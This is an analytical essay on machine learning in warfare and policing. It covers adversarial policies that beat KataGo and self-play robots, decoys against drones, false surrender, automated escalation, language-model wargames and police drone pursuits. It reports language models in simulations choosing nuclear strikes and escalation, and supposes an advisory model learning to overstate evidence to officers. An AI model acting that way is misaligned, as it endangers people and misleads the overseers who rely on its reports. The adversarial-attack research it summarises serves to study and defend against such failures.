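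Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the hide-and-seek experiment to support the claim that machine-learning systems exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the claim applies much less to a drone like the Molniya, which seems to have learned only to recognise images. Such a drone can misidentify an object or fly into a wall, but its training gave it no chance to discover a new way to win.

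The language-model experiments are more relevant to software that advises people than to a drone's last seconds of flight. In a joint statement quoted by Gizmodo, Amnesty International and Access Now object to using language models to generate and prioritise targets. If a developer tuned such a model on the proposals that officers had approved, the officers would take the place of El and Zou's simulated customers, and the model could learn to overstate its evidence. Officers who check each proposal against other intelligence should be harder to mislead than the simulated customers, but officers with only a few seconds for each target may not be.

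## How do opponents exploit a machine trained to win?

Training a machine for a zero-sum game has an attraction that its side effects can hide. In theory, it secures a minimum average result that no opponent can take away. The guarantee rests on the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. A side that follows its equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game averages at least a fixed amount, v, called the value of the game. The exploitability of a policy π is how far the most damaging opponent can push it below that amount:

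exploitability of π = v − min over σ of V(π, σ)

In the earlier example of two drone routes, a defender who guards each route half the time, at random, has an exploitability of zero. A defender who guards the north route 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4.

The guarantee holds only under three conditions, all of which tend to fail in war: the designers have modelled the game correctly, training has reached the equilibrium, and the machine's sensors are accurate.

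### How the guarantee fails

Suppose the attacker finds a third route, over the sea. A defender who still guards only the north and south now loses every time, averaging −1 instead of the calculated zero. A defender who knew about the sea route would guard each route a third of the time and average 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Two thirds of the loss therefore comes from the outdated model and one third from the new route.

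An enemy can also take options away, as a jammer does when it blocks a pilot's commands. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this by having an adversary choose which moves to block for programs that learned small poker games and other simple games by self-play. In the poker games, the adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random blocking in a game with 50 possible states and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531, and further training did not help the programs recover. These games are tiny, so the trend may not continue in a real battle.

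Even with a correct model, training may stop well short of the equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that freezes a trained policy, then trains a new program solely to beat it. The new program eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method in the comparison, so none of those policies was close to an equilibrium. Methods that train against a varied pool of opponents, such as leagues, mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to move reliably, warns that an attacker trained in a zero-sum game may stop improving, leaving the defender robust only to weak attacks.

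A machine that relies on false sensor readings can do worse than one with no sensor. Suppose an attacker takes one of two routes, and the defender scores 1 for guarding the right route and −1 for guarding the wrong one. If a radar identifies the route correctly 90% of the time, a defender who follows it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the attacker learns to make the radar show the wrong route every time, that defender averages −1, while one who ignores the radar and picks a route at random still averages zero.

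### The blocker that never stood up

An experiment with simulated robots produced a similar reversal. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each program, which they called the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could not tamper with the victim's software or sensor data and could only move its own body.

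In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the games. A new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, false one. The runner now beat the new blocker in 99% of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. Information about its opponent's position had helped the runner against the ordinary blocker, but the new blocker had learned to exploit it. Strange behaviour does not explain the new blocker's earlier success, since opponents that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games in this contest.

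The attack was less reliable in simulated sumo, where a fighter that falls over loses at once. The new opponent knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle this opponent, but against two other victims the tactic won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained another blocker against the improved runner, the new one won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. A runner that practised against both kinds of blocker also got worse against the ordinary one, losing 57% of its games, about ten percentage points more than before.

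### KataGo

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so a stronger program might have resisted the attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its internal numbers. As before, they trained an adversary against a frozen copy.

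Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A commander who relied on that estimate for a warning would have received it too late.

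Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. It won every game when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations, or "visits", before each move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

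The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. This undermines the assumption that a machine that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from records of its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from software.

### Three attempts at a defence

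KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against an updated network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others, each against adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

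| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice from selected positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program built on a vision transformer, a different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest, because more search lowers an adversary's win rate. For example, another adversary won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of retraining at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defences did help, but a professional-level program should hardly ever lose to an opponent that plays this badly.

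In the nine rounds, learning to block new attacks took only one-eighteenth of the computing power used to find them. But each defence generalised poorly. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can learn to avoid after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since training only against opponents like itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

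Research since then has reduced the weakness but not removed it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined two network designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and cut the original adversary's success from 70% to 24% over 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. They did not train a new adversary against their network, the test that the earlier defences failed. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now judges most of the once-troublesome positions correctly. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there are too many rare combinations to cover by adding examples. Go Magic published the interview in March 2026, though the conversation may be older.

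KataGo has since added a transformer network, which makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That is encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer program still lost to attacks that use rings of stones. KataGo's published ratings can't show whether its new network resists these attacks, because they come only from games between KataGo's own networks.

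### Would the same attack work on a weapon?

To train their adversary, Wang and colleagues needed a frozen copy of KataGo and a huge number of practice games. No army can stage millions of engagements with an enemy's interceptor, and every failed attempt destroys equipment or kills people. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit.

An enemy may be able to practise on a copy of the machine it faces. Armies recover crashed drones, some of which, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, reportedly carry unencrypted computers. If such drones run standard image-recognition software, an opponent can study similar software without capturing a drone. Evidence is mixed on whether an attack on one program works against another. An adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program. But Pelrine, who understood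 the idea behind the attack, could adapt it and beat Leela Zero too. People at the front may likewise need only a few observations to work out what a drone overlooks.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to defend, since the rules allow few moves and the programs far surpass people. A battlefield has neither advantage, though its physical limits do help the defender in one way, because a soldier has to build a strange situation, which is harder than trying a strange position in Go.

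### Decoys and camouflage

Soldiers used decoys to fool people long before machine learning, so a machine that mistakes a wooden gun for a real one is not necessarily worse than a person. But the machine responds in a fixed way that an enemy can probe, and its score may count the mistake as a success.

Since 2024 Russia has mixed cheap decoy drones into its Shahed attacks. Suppose an attack has 10 armed drones and 30 decoys, and the defender has 20 interceptors that each hit 90% of the time but can't tell armed drones from decoys. They hit 18 drones, of which 4.5 are armed on average, so 5.5 armed drones get through. The interceptors' hit rate is still 90%. A drone that learns to attack burnt-out wrecks raises its score with easy targets it finds itself, but here the enemy supplies them.

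Camouflage causes the machine to overlook real targets. Engineers can respond by loosening the target profile so that a partly hidden vehicle still matches. A looser profile also matches more decoys and civilian vehicles, so this response to the enemy's camouflage may endanger people who live near the front.

*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes a model turtle whose markings led vision software to classify it as a rifle. Eckersley advised armed forces not to use machine learning on any input that an enemy could shape, and warned that classifiers are poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Armies have largely ignored the advice. Following it strictly would rule out almost every weapon that recognises its own targets, because an enemy can always change how a target looks, for example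 by repainting a vehicle.

Drones that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a decoy has a 20% chance of deceiving any one observer. Among 100 crews who judge independently, it will deceive about 20. Among 100 drones with identical software, it may deceive nearly all or nearly none. The average is the same, but the enemy can try more than one decoy. If it tries ten unrelated designs, the chance that at least one deceives nearly the whole fleet is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

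### How fast opponents adapt

The contest between Russia's Shaheds and Ukraine's interceptors has already gone through several rounds. Ukraine announced its autonomous interceptor in June 2026 and was offering extra points for jet-powered drones by December, so priorities can shift within about half a year. Those dates do not show how long either side took to develop a particular countermeasure.

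A machine's performance depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose a new interceptor hits 80% of its targets for two months, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and then hits 30% until its makers release an update. If the update takes four months, the average over the cycle is (2 × 80 + 4 × 30) / 6, or about 47%. If it takes one month, the average is about 63%. A test on the day of delivery would show 80% in both cases.

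Training a system against known attacks may not protect it from variations of them. KataGo's developers added examples of two new attacks to its training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found a variation that beat the network released in May. Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems largely in isolation, although these systems will meet one another in use, and call for adversarial tests with several agents. For a weapon, such a test would need a team that is free to invent new deceptions and gets credit for every one that works, because repeating known attacks would show only whether the developers had fixed old faults.

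### False surrender and real surrender

A machine that sometimes holds its fire gives the enemy something else to exploit. If soldiers know that a drone never attacks near an ambulance, some may park their vehicles beside one. If they know it spares people who raise their hands, some may raise their hands to get closer. Engineers can make the machine require stronger evidence of surrender, but it will then attack more people who really are surrendering.

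Suppose software scores how likely each person is to be surrendering, and the machine spares everyone who scores above a threshold. Suppose also that of 100 people who signal surrender, 90 are sincere and 10 are pretending.

| Setting | Sincere people spared | Pretenders spared | Sincere people attacked | Pretenders who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 80% | 0.9 | 8 |
| Middle | 95% | 60% | 4.5 | 6 |
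| Strict | 70% | 20% | 27 | 2 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting stops six more people faking surrender, but the machine then attacks about 26 more people who have really surrendered. A competitive objective rewards all of these attacks. If each enemy casualty is worth one point and every attack succeeds, the lenient setting scores 2.9 points, the strict one scores 35, and ignoring every surrender scores 100. The law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, so designers cannot simply weigh their deaths against the number of fakers stopped.

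The number of pretenders also depends on the setting. Suppose a soldier who pretends gains 5 if the machine spares him and loses 10 if it attacks. If it spares a fraction f of pretenders, the expected gain from pretending is 5f − 10(1 − f), which is positive only when f exceeds two thirds. The lenient setting therefore encourages false surrender, and the middle one already discourages it. Even if the middle setting deterred every pretender, the machine would still attack 4.5 of the 90 sincere people.

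Game theory's usual remedy for a predictable policy is to randomize it, as when a defender chooses at random which route to guard. A force cannot lawfully randomize its response to surrender, because it would then attack some of the people who surrender to it. Keeping the accepted signals secret would also fail, because people can surrender to a machine only if they know which signals it accepts. A machine that respects surrender must therefore remain exploitable to some degree.

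Better recognition would reduce both errors, but only until pretenders copied the new signals. If a pretender looked exactly like someone sincerely surrendering, the machine would have to spare both or attack both, whatever its threshold. Retraining on known tricks might help for a while, as it did with KataGo. It could also make the machine worse at recognising ordinary surrenders, much as the retrained runner lost more often to an ordinary blocker.

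A more promising approach is to make deception less rewarding. If a false surrender can destroy only a cheap drone, far from any troops, the gain from pretending might fall from 5 to 2. Pretending is then worthwhile only if the machine spares more than 10/12, or 83%, of pretenders, so even the lenient setting discourages it. For this reason, a force that sends machines instead of people can often be more generous. The argument is much weaker for a machine guarding a trench full of soldiers, where one successful pretender could kill several of them.

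## Can opposing machines escalate a conflict that neither side wants?

Two automated forces can do serious damage that nobody planned, because each machine's response can trigger another from the opposing machine. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, could be well under way before the people in charge can confer.

### How a false alarm becomes an exchange of fire

If two armies face each other across a border, each with software that automatically returns fire, a false alarm could start an exchange between them. Suppose a sensor on side A mistakes a stray drone for an attack, and A's software fires at the place the drone came from. B's sensors detect this real attack, and B's software fires back. A's sensors then detect real incoming fire, which seems to confirm the false alarm, and A's software fires again. Apart from the initial error, every machine has worked as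 designed, and neither government has decided to fight.

If system A fires *a* times as much as it has just received, and system B fires *b* times as much, one response from each side multiplies the firing by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Even if both governments have ordered strictly proportionate responses, the exchange will grow if both systems overestimate incoming fire by 30%, because each response is then 1.3 times the size of the last. If each response takes 30 seconds, the twelfth comes after six minutes and is about 23 times as large as the first shot. Officers who need ten minutes for each decision would still be making their first.

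The growth in this example comes from the overestimates. Officers making the same error would reach the same level in two hours, but during that time someone might telephone the other side or discover that the drone was harmless. One restrained side can also stop the exchange. If A returns 1.5 times what it receives and B only 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the firing dies out. But B then takes more damage than it inflicts, so scoring a machine on the difference between the two sides' losses would give it no incentive for such restraint.

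### The flash crash

*Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls such conflicts "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss before the market closed. US regulators traced the crash largely to a mutual fund company's program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, passing 27,000 back and forth in 14 seconds. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader's fake orders.

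The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's software suspended trading for five seconds. Every order went through the exchange, so the halt applied to all traders at once and put none at a disadvantage. Stock exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No institution can halt both sides of a battle in this way or undo losses such as a sunk ship. An army that pauses alone lets its enemy attack without facing return fire.

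In another respect, the analogy exaggerates the danger. A sell order takes effect in a fraction of a second, but missiles often take minutes to arrive, and launchers run out of ammunition. An exchange may end before it spreads, and commanders will sometimes have time to prevent the second or third step. They have the least time when the forces are close together, or when the first strike could destroy the other side's ability to respond.

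### RAND's wargame

There is little direct evidence about how the speed of machines affects escalation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame they ran, in which people played out a conflict under set rules with forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

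Players also changed their machines' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This might work because, in Schelling's theory, a threat is more credible when the side making it has given up the chance to back down. But it also makes an accidental fight more likely. For example, switching to automatic fire might cut the chance of a deliberate attack from 5% to 3%, but war would become more likely overall if the switch added more than about two percentage points of accidental risk.

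Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A warship that turns away slowly may be offering a way out, but an observer has to consider why it turned to recognize the offer. The study was exploratory and relied on a single game, so it can show that fast machines might cause unwanted escalation, but not how likely that is.

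### The experiments of 2024

Most later experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read a briefing and play a national leader. These experiments are most relevant to software that advises commanders. They cannot test the effect of speed, because the game doesn't advance until every player has acted.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, all played by the same language model. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each.

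No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days in any scenario, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the scenario that began without an attack, nuclear strikes made up 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The stated reason for one of its nuclear strikes was "We have it! Let's use it." In the same scenario, nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

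The study's escalation score is less informative than these counts because it adds up actions, so models that do more tend to score higher. It gives 60 points for a nuclear strike, 28 for other violence, 12 for non-violent escalation and 4 for posturing, and subtracts 2 for de-escalation. GPT-4 scored 9.8 in the neutral scenario without any violent acts. Llama-2-Chat attacked other nations and occasionally used nuclear weapons, but scored only 4.4 because it took about a third as many actions. Even the neutral scenario contained a source of conflict, since some nations had the goal of changing the world order and others of preserving it.

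*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played in 21 teams. The game simulated a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of two moves, but there was no clear pattern in the second. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, so the models simulated particular people poorly.

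Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with and without a list of the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese boats about 17 more times per 100 games, and GPT-4 chose to hold fire less often. Both changes make sense if the models gave most weight to the first priority. An instruction to avoid escalation may therefore do little if it ranks below goals that favour shooting first.

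### Do newer models behave differently?

The models in those two experiments are now obsolete. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

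Even a rate of 2% matters in a long crisis. If each of two sides makes 20 independent decisions and has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each time, the chance that at least one side does so is 55%. Real decisions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a low rate per answer is not enough to make an adviser safe.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and for 24% of the escalation questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%), which may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. The study has no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it cannot establish whether the models are more aggressive than people.

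*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six recent models with student teams that had received the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations, three of them international. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation was not unique to the models. The models still explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a commander could read the explanations without noticing how severe the recommended actions had become.

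In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but that figure may be too high. It covers every game that reached the level of a tactical strike or higher on his scale, which ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike. The figure can therefore include games with threats but no nuclear explosions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats.

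The accidents in Payne's games come closest to escalation that neither side wants. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move learned that this was an accident. At 10% per move, two sides that each make ten such moves have an 88% chance of at least one accident. In the actual games, 86% had one. Accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war, once after it chose a final warning and once after it chose a campaign of tactical strikes. They were so destructive because the model had already escalated almost to the highest level. If it had only moved nuclear weapons forward, the worst accident would have been a single tactical strike.

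### The instruction or the model?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The objective was competitive and zero-sum, and neither side gained from a stable peace. Threats against cities also counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded first use. The models received descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they had access to the changes in territory.

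The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, that the side with more territory at the deadline would take everything. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level rose from forward deployment of nuclear weapons in games without a deadline to threats against cities in games with one. Payne treats the deadline as the likely cause but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines were also the ones that threatened players with annihilation or the overthrow of their government, so the wording could account for much of the change.

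League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends mostly on the goal the AI is given. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim their result is conclusive. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training data, which they think contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

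Payne's results show that escalation depends on the model as well as the rules. In a scenario about a test of alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The evidence is limited to one game per pairing, but the difference is large. A competitive goal probably makes escalation more likely, and the model's tendencies then affect how far the escalation goes.

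Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, has more games and a simpler design. Copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or wait, and any attack ended the game. Each side's best outcome was to attack alone, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then suffering an attack without having made one. Chupilkin tested four models and ran 80 games of each version:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
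|---|---|
| Two sides, unknown number of rounds, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with three sides | 81.3% |
| Two sides that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two sides, unknown number of rounds, with messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts this result when both sides know the number of rounds. In the last round, neither side has later rounds to protect, so both should attack. If both expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models were therefore following the game's incentives correctly. The game is an imperfect test of unwanted war because each side's preferred outcome is to attack without being attacked.

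The models started fewer wars when they could exchange messages, but the timing suggests that reading the messages was not the cause. Neither side could read the other's messages until the second round, and nearly all the wars in this version began in the first. The prospect of talking, or the more cooperative wording of the prompt, must have restrained the models before they had read anything. A channel between opposing machines might therefore help even before anyone uses it, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether messages can stop a crisis that has already begun.

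All these players, human or machine, risked nothing. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and League and Dawson add that wargames give human players an unrealistic bias towards action. Language models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current position. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

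### People also escalate by mistake

In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A program that compared the recorded altitudes would not have made that mistake or been affected by fear.

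Advisory software could also give leaders more chance to think. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's main effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people reason about escalation, risk and bargaining, not to make launch decisions. A leader could use a model to list innocent explanations for an enemy's move, or to test how a planned warning might look to the other side. This seems sensible, provided the leader has time to question the answers. There is some reason for caution about automating more, since Rivera and colleagues cite older studies in which heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, possibly because the programs ignored harms that are hard to quantify.

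### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had judged it false because a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, he did not trust the system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

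The Petrov incident is a strong argument against connecting a warning system directly to a weapon, but weaker evidence that people in general are reliable. Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the warning was false. Another officer might have passed it on as genuine, although Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

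A well-built program could have done much of Petrov's reasoning instantly and without panic. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If a real attack was certain to set off the alarm, the chance of an attack after an alarm was only about 1%. Suppose also that one real attack in 50 would begin with as few missiles as the system reported, while nearly every false alarm would show only a few. The chance then falls to about 1 in 5,000.

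However, the answer depends on how often the engineers expect their system to fail. If they had put the risk of a false alarm at one night in 10 million, the same calculation would have given a two-thirds chance that the attack was real. Petrov's distrust of a new system corrected for an error its designers had not foreseen. A program could include a similar allowance for unknown faults, but someone would have to decide how large to make the allowance before the fault appeared.

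Even an accurate estimate is useful only if the objective takes it into account. In the hold-or-strike example, with an estimate of 1 in 5,000, a side that counted only its own losses would wait, but a machine with the competitive score would still strike.

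## What changes when police machines pursue suspects?

Police can often let a suspect get away. A missile that gets past an interceptor does its damage within seconds, but officers who break off a chase may be able to trace the driver later from the number plate. They also have a duty to protect the person they are chasing, along with everyone else on the road. A competitive objective in which every escape is a defeat is therefore even less suitable for police work than for war.

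### What the machines do and what officers decide

The most automated police drones belong to "drone as first responder" programmes, in which drones wait at fixed sites, often on rooftops, and fly to emergency calls. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from a testing centre for police technology, estimates that 1,700 US agencies use drones but only several dozen have such a programme. A pilot can launch the drone on site or from a control room. A sensor such as a gunshot detector can also launch it, with hardly any human involvement.

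In Miami Beach, police pilots still fly most drone missions by hand, but the department is testing a link to officers' body cameras. When an officer asks for backup at a traffic stop, the camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off, finds the officer and starts filming without anyone steering it. Fairfax County in Virginia wants to automate the decision to launch as well. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, the county wants words such as "gun", "shot" or "fire" in an emergency call to trigger a launch before the dispatcher has finished routing the call. A simple keyword match would also send a drone when a caller says nobody has a gun.

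Many current police drones can fly to an address, avoid obstacles and keep the camera on a person or vehicle an operator has selected. Thermal cameras help them search gardens and fields at night. Inside buildings, police mostly steer small drones and ground robots by remote control to look for armed people before officers go in. In March 2024 a man in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police robot dog three times. Those bullets might have hit officers if they had entered first, which is a strong argument for using such machines.

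Officers usually decide whether to send a drone to a call, whether to keep following someone and whether to make an arrest. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the live call and considers whether a drone would help before asking a pilot to launch. An automatic launch leaves no time for the operator to consider this.

### Slow responses, missing officers and vendors' promises

Police want drones partly because officers are taking longer to respond to calls. CJTTEC reports that the average response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 in 2023 in New Orleans, and from 18 to 33 in New York. Across about 180 US agencies, officer numbers fell by about 5% between 2020 and 2023. Brookhaven's drones arrived in 70 seconds on average in 2024 and were first on the scene at 72% of the calls they answered.

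CJTTEC suggests response time and the number of calls cleared as possible measures of success. If a department measures response time up to the drone's arrival, that time will fall even if a burglary victim still waits two hours for an officer. Neither measure reflects how many people a drone films along the way or follows by mistake.

Vendors also promise that agencies will need fewer operators per drone. *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR* (Lawrence, 2026) presents the argument of Adam Bry, head of the drone maker Skydio, that agencies could expand without adding an operator for every drone. Suppose one operator oversees four drones, and each needs close attention a fifth of the time. If those moments fall independently, at least two drones will need the operator at once about 18% of the time. A riot or a shooting would increase the overlap, because several drones would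 need attention for the same reason.

Skydio says that San Francisco's drone programme has helped a police department 500 officers short to cut crime by 30% in 2025 and make more than 500 arrests. Crime was also falling in many other American cities, so the figure doesn't show how much the drones contributed.

### The chase as a contest

US police conducted about 68,000 vehicle pursuits in 2012, and 351 people died in them, according to Reaves's federal statistical report, *Police Vehicle Pursuits, 2012-2013*. That is one death for every 194 pursuits. Between 1996 and 2015, about 65% of those killed were in the fleeing vehicle and 33% were other road users or bystanders. In a voluntary database of 5,568 pursuits, 69% began with a traffic violation and 9% with a suspected violent felony.

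The toll has grown since. *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,352 deaths over those 15 years and finds that the rate rose by 2% a year after adjusting for population and the number of crashes. Denver7's *Police chase deaths reach record highs in the US, new data shows* gives 577 deaths for 2022. These federal figures are too low. Reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle found 662 deaths from 2017 to 2021 missing from the federal data on fatal pursuits, although some fell outside the government's definition.

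England and Wales have far fewer pursuit-related deaths. *Road traffic fatalities*, from the police watchdog IOPC, records 11 in 2025/26, down from 18 the year before and below an 11-year average of 21. Such small numbers can change abruptly. Police Professional's *IOPC investigates after man dies following Warwickshire police pursuit* mentions a crash that killed seven people, two of them officers, after a 2026 chase in Cleveland, in the north of England.

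A police force that tried only to catch suspects would make chases more dangerous. In *Police Pursuit*, a study for the US Justice Department, Alpert (1997) found that when more police cars joined a chase in the Miami area, the suspect was less likely to escape but someone was more likely to get hurt. Police and suspects have opposed goals but both want to avoid a crash, so a chase is a mixed-motive game.

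In a hypothetical example, a driver counts capture as a cost of 10 and a crash as a cost of 60, and driving fast brings a 5% chance of a crash. The driver's best choice depends on what he thinks is behind him:

| What the driver thinks is following | Chance of capture, slow or fast | Expected cost if slow | Expected cost if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patrol car | 90% or 50% | 9 | 8 |
| Nobody | 20% or 20% | 2 | 5 |
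| A drone that he can't outrun | 80% or 75% | 8 | 10.5 |
| A drone that he might outrun | 80% or 40% | 8 | 7 |

A fleeing driver speeds when a patrol car is chasing him and slows down when he thinks nobody is following. If a drone is following him and he hasn't noticed it, he slows down while the police still know where he is. If he has noticed it, he slows down only if he believes that speeding won't help.

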